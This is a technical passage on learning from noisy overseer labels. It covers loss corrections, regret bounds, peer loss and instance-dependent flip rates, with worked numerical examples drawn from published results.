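The learner may still need a correction if it uses the same grades for another purpose. For example, it might train a filter to predict whether an answer is good, then discard the answers the filter rejects. Because this filter accepts or rejects each answer, its threshold shifts as described above. The shift doesn't matter if the learner only uses the filter's scores to rank answers.

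### Learning a continuous score

Many learners adjust a numerical score instead of choosing among K fixed policies. They accept an item if its score t is positive and train on a surrogate loss, a smoother substitute for the count of mistakes. For example, the logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−t)) for a good item and ln(1 + exp(t)) for a bad one. The correction formula works for any such loss because the two equations hold separately at each score.

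The noise now affects the regret through the steepness of the loss. A loss has Lipschitz constant L if changing the score by one unit never changes the loss by more than L. After a "good" label, the corrected loss combines 1 − β times one slope and α times another, all divided by J, so its own slope is at most (1 + α − β)L/J. After a "bad" label, the limit is (1 − α + β)L/J. The larger of the two is the new Lipschitz constant:

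L′ = (1 + |α − β|) L / J

This is never more than 2L/J, and for symmetric flips it is L/(1 − 2p). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, it is 2L. Symmetric flips with p = 0.2 have the same J, but the value is about 1.67L.

Natarajan and colleagues use this constant to bound the regret of online gradient descent. The learner represents each item as a feature vector of length at most R and scores it by taking the dot product with a coefficient vector v(t) of length at most D. After each label, it moves v(t) a small step against the gradient g(t) of the corrected loss, then shrinks the result to length D if it is longer.

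To derive the bound, compare v(t) with any fixed coefficient vector u of length at most D. Shrinking never moves the learner's vector further from u, so

|v(t+1) − u|² ≤ |v(t) − u|² − 2η g(t)·(v(t) − u) + η² |g(t)|²

where η is the step size. The learner starts at zero, so the squared distance to u is at most D² at first. It can never become negative, and the length of g(t) is at most L′R. Summing over the rounds and rearranging gives

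Σ g(t)·(v(t) − u) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηT(L′R)²/2

The right side equals L′RD√T when η = D/(L′R√T). Given the past, g(t) averages to the gradient of the true loss. For a convex loss, the tangent at v(t) lies on or below the curve, so the true gradient times v(t) − u is at least the difference in loss between v(t) and u. The expected regret is therefore at most

(1 + |α − β|) × LRD√T / J

For the logistic loss, L is 1. With R = 1, D = 10 and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 3,162 for correct labels, 5,270 for a symmetric flip rate of 0.2, and 6,325 for α = 0.3 and β = 0.1.

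These numbers measure total logistic loss rather than the number of wrong verdicts. Natarajan and colleagues connect loss to error rate for items drawn from a fixed distribution. If a loss is "classification calibrated", a rule whose average loss is close to the lowest possible also has an error rate close to the lowest possible. A restricted set of rules, such as linear scores, may not contain one that comes close to either minimum.

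### When the corrected loss stays convex

A convex loss has no false minima in which an algorithm can get stuck. The corrected loss may not be convex even when the original loss is, because it subtracts one loss from another. It remains convex if the losses for good and bad items have the same curvature at every score. The curvature after a "good" label is then (1 − β − α)/J times the original curvature, and this factor equals 1 because J = 1 − β − α.

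The logistic loss meets this condition because its two versions differ only by t. After a "good" label, the corrected loss is

ln(1 + exp(−t)) − (α/J) t

The correction adds a linear term to the loss, so the curvature doesn't change. However, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, this loss falls without limit as the score grows. A model flexible enough to fit each label separately could keep lowering its total corrected loss by making its scores more extreme, without becoming more accurate. In the online bound, the limits on D and R prevent this.

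The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, fails the condition. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − t) for a good item and max(0, 1 + t) for a bad one. With the same rates, the slope of the corrected loss after a "good" label is −1.5 for scores below −1, −2 between −1 and 1, and −0.5 above 1. The corrected loss is not convex, because its slope drops from −1.5 to −2 and the slope of a convex function never decreases.

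Online gradient descent can still use the hinge loss. Its proof requires convexity only on average, and the corrected loss, averaged over the label noise, is the original hinge loss. But if a learner minimises the total corrected loss over a fixed batch, that total may not be convex. Natarajan and colleagues show that, for linear scores, the total is close to a convex function when the batch is large. The learner can minimise the highest convex function that lies below the total, although that function is usually hard to compute.

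Weighting avoids the problem because a positive multiple of a convex loss is convex. A learner can multiply the loss by 0.6 after a "good" label and by 0.4 after a "bad" one, the same weights it used to count disagreements. With surrogate losses, the weighted loss no longer averages to a multiple of the true loss, but Natarajan and colleagues prove that it still leads to the best possible classifier if the set of rules is rich enough. Liu and Tao instead give each example its own non-negative weight, so that the weighted loss averages to the true loss. The learner must then estimate the chance of each label for every item.

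Natarajan and colleagues compared the corrected logistic loss with a weighted support vector machine on six standard data sets, flipping labels at rates that included α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. At these rates, the corrected loss was more accurate on four of the six and the weighted method on the other two. The corrected loss reached 84% accuracy on heart disease data, against 57% for the weighted method, but 80% against 92% on thyroid data, so neither method is a safe default.

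Song and colleagues compare the corrected logistic loss with maximum likelihood, which fits the coefficients that make the noisy labels most probable. Both methods converge to the true coefficients if the logistic model is right, the error rates are known, and the number of features is fixed. Maximum likelihood has the smaller variance, but its objective isn't convex.

### Losses that need no correction

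Some surrogate losses tolerate symmetric flips as they are. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, consider losses for which ℓ(good) + ℓ(bad) equals the same constant S at every score. A flipped label then replaces the true loss with S minus the true loss, so

average observed loss = (1 − p) × true loss + p × (S − true loss) = pS + (1 − 2p) × true loss

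This relation is why raw labels were safe for counting mistakes, where S is 1. Other losses with a constant sum include the sigmoid loss, which is 1/(1 + exp(t)) for a good item and 1/(1 + exp(−t)) for a bad one, and the ramp loss, which is a hinge loss with a cap.

These losses are not convex. If a loss is never negative and its values for a good and a bad item at the same score always sum to a constant S, it must stay between 0 and S at every score. A convex function can do that only if it is constant, which would make the loss useless. The linear "unhinged" loss, 1 − t for a good item and 1 + t for a bad one, is convex and has a constant sum, but it can be negative.

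Even when label flips are symmetric, minimising a common type of convex loss over linear scores can produce a classifier close to random guessing. This result is by Long and Servedio, and Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) recall it in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. But if the learner can choose any scoring function, uncorrected convex losses are safe under symmetric flips because the threshold stays at 0.5.

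When the rates differ, correction is still necessary, but it is simpler if the losses for the two labels sum to a constant S. Substituting S − ℓ(good) for ℓ(bad) in the correction formula shows that the corrected loss is a constant plus (1 + α − β)/J times the ordinary loss after a "good" label, and a constant plus (1 − α + β)/J times the ordinary loss after a "bad" one. The constants do not affect the choice of rule, so weights in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 also correct the sigmoid and ramp losses exactly. Ghosh and colleagues prove the same result in a different form.

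### The cost of a misestimated rate

So far the learner has known the two rates, or at least their difference. Suppose it has only estimates, α̂ and β̂, whose sum is below 1. Let e be the error in the estimated difference:

e = (α̂ − β̂) − (α − β)

Write Ĵ for 1 − α̂ − β̂. If the learner uses the estimates in the correction formula, a wrongful rejection adds on average

[(1 − α)(1 + α̂ − β̂) − α(1 − α̂ + β̂)] / Ĵ = (J + e) / Ĵ

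to a policy's recorded loss, and the same calculation for a wrongful acceptance gives (J − e)/Ĵ. The regret on recorded losses is still at most 2√(T ln K)/Ĵ, because the exponential-weights inequality holds for any recorded numbers. Multiplying through by Ĵ leaves J times the true regret, plus e times a quantity that depends on how the learner's mistakes divide between the two kinds. This quantity is at most M in size, where M is the expected number of rounds in which the learner and the best policy give different verdicts. The result is

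Regret(T) ≤ [2√(T ln K) + |e| M] / J

Since M can grow in proportion to T, an error in the estimated rates can cause a fixed loss per round that more data does not remove. Using raw labels is equivalent to setting α̂ = β̂ = 0. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, this gives e = −0.2, which is why the learner stayed with policy A. Equal errors in the two estimates cancel, so a learner that believed the rates were 0.4 and 0.2 would have e = 0 and lose nothing from the errors.

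The learner can choose correctly between two particular policies even with inexact estimates. For A and B, it does so if its estimate of α − β is above 0.08, and the true value is 0.2. A guarantee for any set of policies requires more accuracy. For 100 policies and 100,000 rounds, 2√(T ln K) is about 1,357, so if M is close to T, the term with e is larger once e exceeds about 0.014. To estimate α − β with a standard error of 0.014, someone would have to check the overseer's labels on roughly 1,600 items known to be good and 1,600 known to be bad. The number of checks must grow in proportion to T for the term with e to grow no faster than the rest of the bound.

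Natarajan and colleagues tested misestimated noise rates on the same six data sets. The two true rates were equal, and the learner's values for them were off by 0.1 to 0.4. Accuracy fell as the error in these values grew, but in most cases stayed close to the accuracy with the correct rates.

### Estimating the rates from noisy labels

Checking labels against a known truth may be expensive or impossible. Liu and Tao show how to estimate both rates from noisy labels alone. The chance that the overseer marks an item good is β plus J times the chance that the item is good. This sum is never below β, and it equals β when the item is certain to be bad. The smallest chance of a "good" label over all items is therefore an estimate of β. Likewise, the smallest chance of a "bad" label estimates α.

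This method needs some items that are certain to be good and others that are certain to be bad. If even the clearest bad items have a 5% chance of being good, the estimate of β is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13 instead of 0.1. Liu and Tao consider this requirement mild because items far from the boundary between the classes are usually clear. The learner must also estimate the label probabilities from data, and the lowest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too low.

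Without an assumption of this kind, noisy labels cannot determine the error rates. Suppose the overseer marks 46% of a certain type of item as good. If α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, 60% of those items are good and the learner should accept them. If the overseer never errs, only 46% are good and the learner should reject them. The labels alone may fit both explanations equally well. Song and colleagues note that a logistic model of the true labels determines the rates, but that small departures from the model can greatly change the estimates.

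Unlike the regret bounds, these methods also assume that the items come from a fixed distribution. If an adversary chooses the items, there may be no stable relation between features and labels to estimate from. Checks against known truth still work as long as the overseer's error rates stay the same.

### Peer loss

Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, subtract a second loss so that the learner doesn't need to estimate the error rates. The idea comes from peer prediction, which studies how to reward people for honest reports when nobody can check the truth. For each item, the learner computes the ordinary loss of its verdict against the noisy label. It then draws two other items at random and subtracts the loss from comparing its verdict on one with the noisy label of the other. For a policy that always outputs "good", the two losses cancel on average.

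The subtraction removes the distortion that the unequal rates cause. For any verdict, the average observed loss is

J × true loss + α ℓ(bad) + β ℓ(good)

whether the item is good or bad. The last two terms depend on the verdict but not on the truth. They have the same average in the loss that the learner subtracts, so they cancel. The average peer loss on noisy labels is therefore J times the average peer loss on correct labels, and the learner only needs to know that α + β is below 1.

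However, Liu and Guo show that minimising peer loss minimises the share of good items rejected plus the share of bad items accepted, rather than the overall error rate. The two are equivalent when half of the items are good. In that case, policy A rejects 30% of good items and policy B accepts 20% of bad ones, so the learner correctly chooses B. If 80% of the items are good, A rejects about 19% of good items and B accepts 50% of bad ones, so the learner chooses A even though A makes more mistakes overall. With these two policies, the learner chooses the worse one whenever more than 60% of the items are good.

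Liu and Guo correct for this by multiplying the subtracted loss by a weight. Their formula for the best weight simplifies to β − α divided by the amount by which the share of "good" labels exceeds the share of "bad" ones, so it still requires the difference between the rates. They suggest tuning the weight on held-out data, or balancing the data so that half of the items are good. Balancing is not straightforward with only noisy labels, because equal numbers of "good" and "bad" labels do not mean equal numbers of good and bad items.

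In Liu and Guo's main comparison, which used small neural networks, peer loss was more accurate than a corrected loss that used the true rates on five of six data sets with balanced classes, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. On the diabetes data, peer loss reached 83% accuracy and the corrected loss 78%. An unbiased corrected loss can vary widely on a limited sample, so knowing the rates does not guarantee the best result. The theory behind peer loss assumes that items are independent draws from one distribution, so it gives no regret bound against an adversary.

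## Why the factor cannot be removed, and where it is larger

Flipped labels multiply the regret of exponential weights by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p), and no other algorithm can avoid this factor. In their Theorem 5, Resler and Mansour describe a problem on which every algorithm has regret of at least order √(T ln K)/(1 − 2p).

### How flips hide the better policy

In this problem, an adversary picks one of the K policies at random and makes it slightly better than the rest. The favoured policy gives a bad answer with probability 1/2 − δ in each round, and every other policy does so with probability 1/2. The overseer then flips each loss with probability p. The ordinary policies still have an average observed loss of 1/2, while the favoured policy has

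p + (1 − 2p)(1/2 − δ) = 1/2 − (1 − 2p)δ

Its true advantage is δ, but the learner can see an advantage of only (1 − 2p)δ.

After T rounds, the favoured policy's observed total is about (1 − 2p)δT below T/2. The other totals vary by chance, and the lowest of them typically falls below T/2 by an amount of order √(T ln K). The learner's best guess is the policy with the lowest observed total, and this is often the wrong one until the visible lead outgrows the chance variation. That takes a number of rounds of order

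T ≈ ln K / ((1 − 2p)²δ²)

For 100 policies and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,800 rounds with perfect labels and 46,000 at p = 0.4.

The adversary knows T and sets δ to √(ln K / T)/(6(1 − 2p)), or to 1/2 if that is smaller. Resler and Mansour show that, with probability at least 1/4, some ordinary policy then has a lower observed total than the favoured one after T rounds. In earlier rounds the learner has even fewer labels, so in every round it picks an ordinary policy with probability at least 1/4. Each such pick costs δ on average. When δ is below its cap, the regret is therefore at least

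Tδ/4 = √(T ln K)/(24(1 − 2p))

The lower bound is 1/48 of the upper bound. Both depend on T, K and p in the same way, but the constant factor is known only to within a factor of 48.

The theorem requires T ≥ 2 ln K rounds, K ≥ e¹⁸ (about 66 million) policies, and a flip rate p strictly between 1/4 and 1/2. The conditions on T and K come from an estimate of how low the smallest of many random totals falls, and they exclude the examples with 100 policies. The restriction on p seems unnecessary, because the proof never uses it. A simpler argument also gives the result for p up to 1/4. A learner with perfect labels could flip some of them itself, so noise cannot make the problem easier. Regret without noise is already of order √(T ln K), and the factor 1/(1 − 2p) is at most 2 at these flip rates.

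### Regret and the number of labels

Label noise multiplies regret by 1/(1 − 2p), but it multiplies the number of labels needed for a given average regret by the square of that factor. The upper bound guarantees an average regret of a per round after 4 ln K/((1 − 2p)²a²) rounds. The table applies this formula to 100 policies.

| Flip rate p | Regret multiplied by | Labels multiplied by | Labels for an average regret of 1 per 100 rounds | Rounds before the bound falls below T |
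|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 184,000 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 288,000 | 29 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 737,000 | 74 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 | 4.6 million | 461 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 100 | 18.4 million | 1,842 |

Raising p from 0.4 to 0.45 quadruples the number of labels needed. An estimate of p from rater agreement (covered in a later section) therefore has to be accurate when p is close to one half.

As p approaches one half, the upper bound eventually exceeds T and guarantees nothing. The lower bound shows that no learner can avoid large regret when p is close enough to one half. When 1 − 2p is at most a third of √(ln K / T), δ reaches its cap of 1/2, so the favoured policy never gives a bad answer, yet every learner has regret of at least T/8. With 66 million policies and 100,000 rounds, this happens once p is above about 0.4978, and the learner then gives at least 12,500 more bad answers than the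 favoured policy. The upper bound exceeds T slightly earlier, once p is above about 0.487.

### When the overseer grades only the answer given

So far, the learner has observed a loss for all K policies in every round. Under bandit feedback it observes a loss only for the policy it picks, so it estimates the losses by importance weighting. If it picks policy i, it records the observed loss divided by q(i, t), the probability of picking i in round t, and it records 0 for every other policy. For example, if a policy has probability 0.1 and its answer gets a bad mark, which is a loss of 1, the recorded loss is 10. The policy would get 0 in the other nine rounds out of ten, so its recorded loss averages 1, which equals the actual loss.

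These estimates are right on average but vary more. The average square of a policy's recorded loss can be as large as 1/q(i, t). Weighting by q(i, t) and adding up over the policies gives at most K, where full information gives at most 1. The exponential-weights inequality then bounds the regret on observed losses by (ln K)/η + ηTK. With a step size of √(ln K/(TK)), this is 2√(TK ln K), and dividing by 1 − 2p gives Resler and Mansour's Theorem 12:

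Regret(T) ≤ 2√(TK ln K)/(1 − 2p)

The learner does not need to know p. For 100 policies, 100,000 rounds and p = 0.2, the bound is about 22,620, ten times the bound with full information.

Their Theorem 13 gives a lower bound of order √(TK)/(1 − 2p), up to a limit proportional to T, for every flip rate p between 0 and one half. To detect a visible advantage of (1 − 2p)δ in one policy, the learner needs about 1/((1 − 2p)²δ²) labels for that policy. It doesn't know which policy to test, so it has to divide its labels among all K policies.

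Grades from an overseer who sees only the output produced resemble bandit feedback. *Learning Multiclass Classifier Under Noisy Bandit Feedback* (Agarwal, 2020) studies a learner that assigns each item to one of several classes and receives only a signal, sometimes incorrect, of whether its choice was right. With ten classes, even an accurate signal that the choice was wrong leaves nine possibilities. Agarwal's method also relies on an unbiased estimate of the true feedback.

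The resemblance is weaker when policies often give the same answer, because one grade then scores every policy that gave it. The learner can divide the observed loss by the total probability of that answer and record the result for each of those policies. If the policies never give more than A different answers in a round, the same calculation bounds the regret by 2√(TA ln K)/(1 − 2p). With 100 policies but only four answers, the bound in the example falls from 22,620 to about 4,520. Policies that write free text rarely produce identical answers, so A is close to K for them.

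### When one policy is always right

A factor of 1/(1 − 2p) is too optimistic if the comparison set contains a policy that never errs. With perfect labels, the learner's regret then stops growing at about ln K, because each mistake exposes the policies that made it. Flipped labels still leave a limit that does not depend on T, but they raise it by roughly the square of the usual factor. In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz prove that, when policies give yes-or-no verdicts, the expected number of true mistakes is at most

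ln K / (1 − 2√(p(1 − p)))

They prove this by induction from the last round backwards, but the calculation also works forwards. Let R be the total weight of all policies divided by the weight of the perfect one, so that R starts at K and never falls below 1. Let v be the share of the weight on policies that are wrong about the current item, which is also the learner's chance of making a mistake. If the label is correct, the wrong policies shrink by exp(−η), and R is multiplied by 1 − v + v exp(−η). If the overseer flips the label, the perfect policy and all those that agree with it shrink instead, and R is multiplied by 1 − v + v exp(η). Since ln(1 + z) is at most z, the average change in ln R is at most

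−v × [1 − (1 − p) exp(−η) − p exp(η)]

The bracket is largest when exp(η) = √((1 − p)/p), where it equals 1 − 2√(p(1 − p)). Because ln R starts at ln K and cannot go below zero, the sum of all the v's is at most ln K divided by the bracket. The average of that sum over the labels is the expected number of mistakes.

The denominator equals (1 − 2p)²/(1 + 2√(p(1 − p))), so the factor is between one and two times 1/(1 − 2p)². The last column of the table is for 100 policies.

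| Flip rate p | 1/(1 − 2p) | 1/(1 − 2p)² | Factor with a perfect policy | Bound on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5 | 23 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 | 49.5 | 228 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 100 | 199.5 | 919 |

The square appears because the adversary can no longer choose a small δ. In the earlier lower bound, the learner needed 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels to detect a given advantage, but each wrong choice added only δ to the regret. Here, each wrong verdict counts as a full mistake, so the number of mistakes grows by the same factor as the number of labels needed.

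The total is still small. For 100 policies, 100,000 rounds and p = 0.2, the learner makes at most 23 mistakes on average, while the general bound guarantees only that regret is at most 2,262. The learner can also be far more accurate than its overseer. At p = 0.25, the overseer mislabels about 25,000 of the 100,000 items, and the learner makes at most 34 mistakes on average.

For this, the learner must use much larger steps and know roughly how often the overseer errs. At p = 0.2, exp(η) is 2, so one mark against a policy halves its weight, whereas the step size for the general bound removes less than 1%. The bracket is positive only if exp(η) is between 1 and (1 − p)/p. If a learner assumed p = 0.2 when the true rate was 0.4, it would set exp(η) to 2, above the limit of 1.5, and the guarantee would fail.

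A similar bound holds if the policy makes m mistakes in total. At p = 0.2, each mistake raises ln R by at most 0.7 on average, so by the same calculation the learner makes at most 5 ln K + 3.5m mistakes in expectation. With 100 policies and m = 10, that is 58. Subtracting the policy's m mistakes gives a regret bound of 23 + 2.5m, which stays below 2,262 until m reaches about 900, or 0.9% of the 100,000 rounds.

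### Infinite sets of policies

Some infinite sets of policies also have a finite mistake bound with perfect labels. One example is the set of all policies that accept exactly one item from an endless list and reject the rest. If one of these policies is right, a learner can reject every item until a label proves it wrong. That label reveals the good item, so the learner makes at most one mistake. The smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee is called the set's Littlestone dimension, d, which is 1 in this example.

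With flipped labels, Ben-David and colleagues prove a bound of d ln T/(1 − 2√(p(1 − p))). Their learner applies exponential weights to a finite list of simulated policies. Each policy runs the best noiseless learner with a different guess about which rounds that learner would get wrong. One guess reproduces the right policy exactly, and there are roughly T^d guesses, so d ln T replaces ln K. In the example, the bound rises from one mistake without noise to about 58 over 100,000 rounds at p = 0.2.

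The ln T term is unavoidable for sets like this one. Suppose the adversary repeatedly shows the same 10,000 items, only one of which is good. At p = 0.2, a bad item has a 0.00032 chance of getting five "good" labels in a row, so after five passes about three bad items will have only "good" labels. The learner cannot reliably tell them from the good one, so it has a substantial chance of making a mistake in each pass. The number of passes before the learner can tell them apart grows with the logarithm of the number of items, and an infinite list lets the adversary use more items when T is larger. With noise, the limit on mistakes therefore grows with ln T instead of staying fixed, so the increase is not a constant factor. Ben-David and colleagues leave open whether this happens for every infinite set with a finite Littlestone dimension.

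### The Hellinger gap

The expression 1 − 2√(p(1 − p)) is half of a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023), in *Robust Online Classification*, use this measure to extend the analysis of a perfect policy to other kinds of label noise. For an item that is truly good, let P(m) be the probability that the overseer gives it label m, and let Q(m) be the same probability for a bad item. The squared Hellinger distance is

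H² = Σₘ (√P(m) − √Q(m))²

At p = 0.2, the two probabilities of a "good" label are 0.8 and 0.2. Their square roots are about 0.894 and 0.447, and the square of their difference is 0.2. The "bad" label adds another 0.2, so H² = 0.4, twice the denominator in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. Some authors define H² with a factor of one half, which would make it 0.2.

If the noise can take several forms, the Hellinger gap is the smallest H² between any label distribution possible for one true answer and any possible for another. It determines how quickly evidence builds up, because H² equals 2 minus twice the overlap, Σₘ √(P(m)Q(m)), and overlaps multiply over independent labels. At p = 0.2, the overlap is 0.8 for one label and about 0.11 for ten. At p = 0.4, it is 0.98 for one label, and reaching 0.11 takes about 109 labels.

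Wu and colleagues prove that, for any noise with a given gap, there is a set of K policies on which every learner makes on the order of ln K/gap mistakes. Their construction uses about log₂ K items, each of which could independently be good or bad. The adversary repeats one item many times before moving to the next. The learner needs about 1/gap labels to classify each item, and until then it is often wrong. For symmetric flips, the gap is of order (1 − 2p)², so the squared factor in the perfect-policy bound cannot be removed either.

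Wu and colleagues' general algorithm makes at most order (ln K)²/gap mistakes with high probability. For every pair of policies, it tests which fits the labels better on the items where they disagree. At p = 0.2, about 19 such items are enough for 95% confidence in one test. The algorithm discards policies that fail these tests too often and picks at random among the rest. If each true answer has a single fixed label distribution, as with constant flip rates, a different algorithm removes one factor of ln K. For symmetric flips, they also give an explicit bound for a single run. With 100 policies and p = 0.2, the learner makes at most 118 mistakes with 95% probability.

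When one policy is always right, J does not fully describe an overseer with unequal error rates. An overseer who flips labels symmetrically with p = 0.45 has J = 0.1 and a gap of about 0.010. An overseer who marks 90% of good items bad but never marks a bad item good also has J = 0.1, but her gap is about 0.103, so the learner needs roughly a tenth as many labels. The learner gains little from most of her labels, but a "good" label proves that the item is good. For any overseer who never marks a bad item good, the number of labels needed grows like 1/J as J shrinks, instead of 1/J².

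## Flip rates that differ from item to item

The bounds so far assume that the overseer's error rates are the same for every item, which is unlikely for human overseers. Menon and colleagues expect more label noise on items that are intrinsically hard to judge, and Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, adds that rare items may have higher error rates because people find them harder to recognise. This variation can make a learner prefer the worse of two policies, even if every flip rate is below one half.

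Suppose half the items are easy, with a flip rate of 0.05, and half are hard, with a flip rate of 0.45. Policy A is always right on hard items but wrong on 20% of easy ones. Policy B is always right on easy items and always wrong on hard ones.

| Policy | True loss, easy | True loss, hard | True average | Observed loss, easy | Observed loss, hard | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
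| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

A makes 0.4 fewer mistakes per round than B on average, but the raw labels make B look better by 0.04. Over 100,000 rounds, B appears to make about 4,000 fewer mistakes than A, with a standard deviation of only about 245. A learner that uses raw labels therefore almost always settles on B, and more rounds make this even more likely. Over the 100,000 rounds, it gives about 40,000 more wrong verdicts than it would with A.

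The average flip rate here is 0.25. If every item had that rate, A would look better than B by 0.2. Correcting the labels with the average rate still leaves B ahead, because it multiplies every gap by the same factor.

### How flips reweight the items

If all policies share the same flip rate p(x) on an item x, the upward shift in their observed losses cancels as before. For any two policies,

observed gap on item x = (1 − 2p(x)) × true gap on item x

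The noise therefore gives each item a weight of 1 − 2p(x). Easy items have a weight of 0.9 and hard ones 0.1, so a mistake on an easy item counts nine times as much. Averaging over the items gives

average observed gap = average weight × average true gap + covariance of weight and true gap

For A's advantage over B, this is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.24 = −0.04. If the covariance were zero, the variation in flip rates would not harm the ranking. The ranking can reverse when one policy's advantage lies mainly on items the overseer judges badly.

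A more accurate overseer can make the problem worse. If she stopped making mistakes on easy items but still flipped hard ones at a rate of 0.45, B's apparent lead would grow from 0.04 to 0.05. If her flip rate on easy items stayed at 0.05, A would appear ahead only if her rate on hard items fell below 0.41.

The flip rate may also depend on the answer, for instance when the overseer grades free text and some policies write answers that are harder to check. The shift in observed loss then no longer cancels when policies are compared. Suppose one policy always gives good answers, but the overseer misjudges 45% of them. A rival gives bad answers 40% of the time, and the overseer misjudges 5% of its answers. The first policy's average observed loss is 0.45 and the rival's is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.41, so the rival looks better than a perfect policy.

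### When the learner sees each flip rate

Resler and Mansour analyse random flip rates. In each round, they draw each policy's flip rate uniformly between 0 and 1/2, and the rates of different policies may be related. The adversary can see the rates before choosing the losses.

If the learner also sees each item's flip rate p, it can use that rate to correct the observed loss. The regret bound then depends on the average of 1/(1 − 2p)², which is infinite under the uniform distribution because p can be arbitrarily close to one half.

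The learner in their Theorem 6 therefore discards the noisiest labels. It chooses a threshold θ and records an estimate of 0 whenever 1 − 2p is below θ. This happens with probability θ, and each discarded label hides a loss of at most 1, so discarding adds at most θT to the regret. Among the labels it keeps, the average square contributes at most 1/θ, because the integral of 1/s² from θ to 1 is 1/θ − 1. The exponential-weights inequality then gives

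Regret(T) ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/θ + θT

With η = (ln K / T)^(2/3) and θ = (ln K / T)^(1/3), all three terms are equal, and the bound is 3T^(2/3)(ln K)^(1/3).

For 100 policies and 100,000 rounds, θ is about 0.036. The learner discards only the 3.6% of labels with a flip rate above 0.482, and its regret is at most about 10,750. A constant flip rate of 0.25, equal to the average here, gives a bound of 2,714. The difference also grows over time, since halving the average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds instead of four. Variable noise therefore increases regret by more than a constant factor, even when the learner knows every rate.

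Their Theorem 7 shows that no algorithm can improve on this order. The adversary gives every policy a loss of 0 whenever 1 − 2p is at least θ, so the cleaner labels carry no information about which policy is best. In the remaining rounds, of which there are about θT, a secretly favoured policy gives a bad answer with probability 1/3 and the others with probability 1/2. These rounds are at least as hard as a problem with θT rounds and a constant signal of θ, for which the earlier lower bound is of order

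√(θT ln K)/θ = T^(2/3)(ln K)^(1/3)

The proof relies on that earlier bound, so strictly it also needs a very large number of policies.

### When the rates are hidden

Resler and Mansour prove in Theorem 11 that the learner's regret can grow in proportion to T if it can't see the flip rates. Their proof uses two policies. The better one gives a bad answer with probability 1/4, whatever the flip rate. The adversary makes the other policy's answer good when the flip rate is below 1/4 and bad when the rate is above 1/4, so this policy gives a bad answer half the time.

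The better policy has an average flip rate of 1/4, and its chance of a bad mark is

1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8

The worse policy's good answers have an average flip rate of 1/8, so they get a bad mark with probability 1/8. Its bad answers have an average flip rate of 3/8, so they get a bad mark with probability 5/8. Half its answers are good and half are bad, so its overall probability of a bad mark is again 3/8, and the labels can't distinguish the two policies. The learner therefore picks the worse one half the time on average, and each such pick adds 1/4 to its expected regret, for a total of T/8. Over 100,000 rounds, that is 12,500 extra bad answers.

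The two policies tie because the worse one makes twice as many mistakes, but its mistakes have half the average weight, 1/4 instead of 1/2.

### When one policy is best on every item

Variable flip rates can't reverse the ranking if the comparison policy is at least as good as every other policy on each single item. Let k be such a policy, let all policies share the same flip rate on an item, and let m be the largest flip rate, with m below one half. The proof takes three lines:

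1. On each item, the observed gap between any policy and k is 1 − 2p(x) times the true gap.
2. The true gap is never negative, so the observed gap is at least 1 − 2m times the true gap.
3. Summing over the rounds, (1 − 2m) × Regret(T) is at most the regret on observed losses, which is at most 2√(T ln K).

Regret is therefore at most 2√(T ln K)/(1 − 2m), and the learner doesn't need to know the flip rates. If the largest rate, m, is 0.45, the bound is about 13,570 for 100 policies and 100,000 rounds.

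Neither A nor B meets the condition, because each is better than the other on some items. If we add a policy C that gives B's verdict on easy items and A's on hard ones, C is always right. Its average observed loss is 0.25, against 0.30 for B and 0.34 for A, so the learner settles on C. Without C, the learner went wrong because the comparison set forced it to trade mistakes on easy items against mistakes on hard ones.

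Menon and colleagues prove the corresponding result for items drawn from a fixed distribution, where even the true label may be uncertain. Flipping labels at rate p(x) multiplies the gap between an item's chance of a "good" label and one half by 1 − 2p(x). An item with a 60% chance of being good and a flip rate of 0.45 gets a "good" label 51% of the time, so accepting it is still the better choice. The same rule is therefore best on every item for both noisy and correct labels. They define a rule's excess error as its error rate above the lowest that any rule could achieve, and show that its excess error on correct labels is at most 1/(1 − 2m) times its excess error on noisy labels, where m is the highest flip rate. They warn that noise may change which rule is best within a restricted set, such as linear scores.

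If one policy is always right, the stronger guarantee from the previous section still holds too. On average, ln R falls least at the largest flip rate, m, so the bound of Ben-David and colleagues applies with m in place of p.

Wu and colleagues go further and allow unknown flip rates arbitrarily close to one half. Their pairwise tests don't require the rates, because they only compare how many labels each policy has matched. If the rates are uniformly distributed and don't depend on the labels, their regret bound grows as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Having a policy that is always right thus avoids the linear regret that hidden rates can otherwise cause.

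The factor 1/(1 − 2m) is too pessimistic when only a few items have flip rates near one half. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, use a cut-off instead of the largest rate. For label flips of this kind, their result says that for any number κ above 0

excess error ≤ share of items with weight κ or less + (excess error on noisy labels)/κ

Suppose 2% of items have flip rates of 0.45 or more, and a rule's excess error on noisy labels is 0.5%. With κ = 0.1, those items add at most 2% to the rule's true excess error, and the rest add at most 0.5%/0.1 = 5%. The total is at most 7%, even if some flip rates are 0.499.

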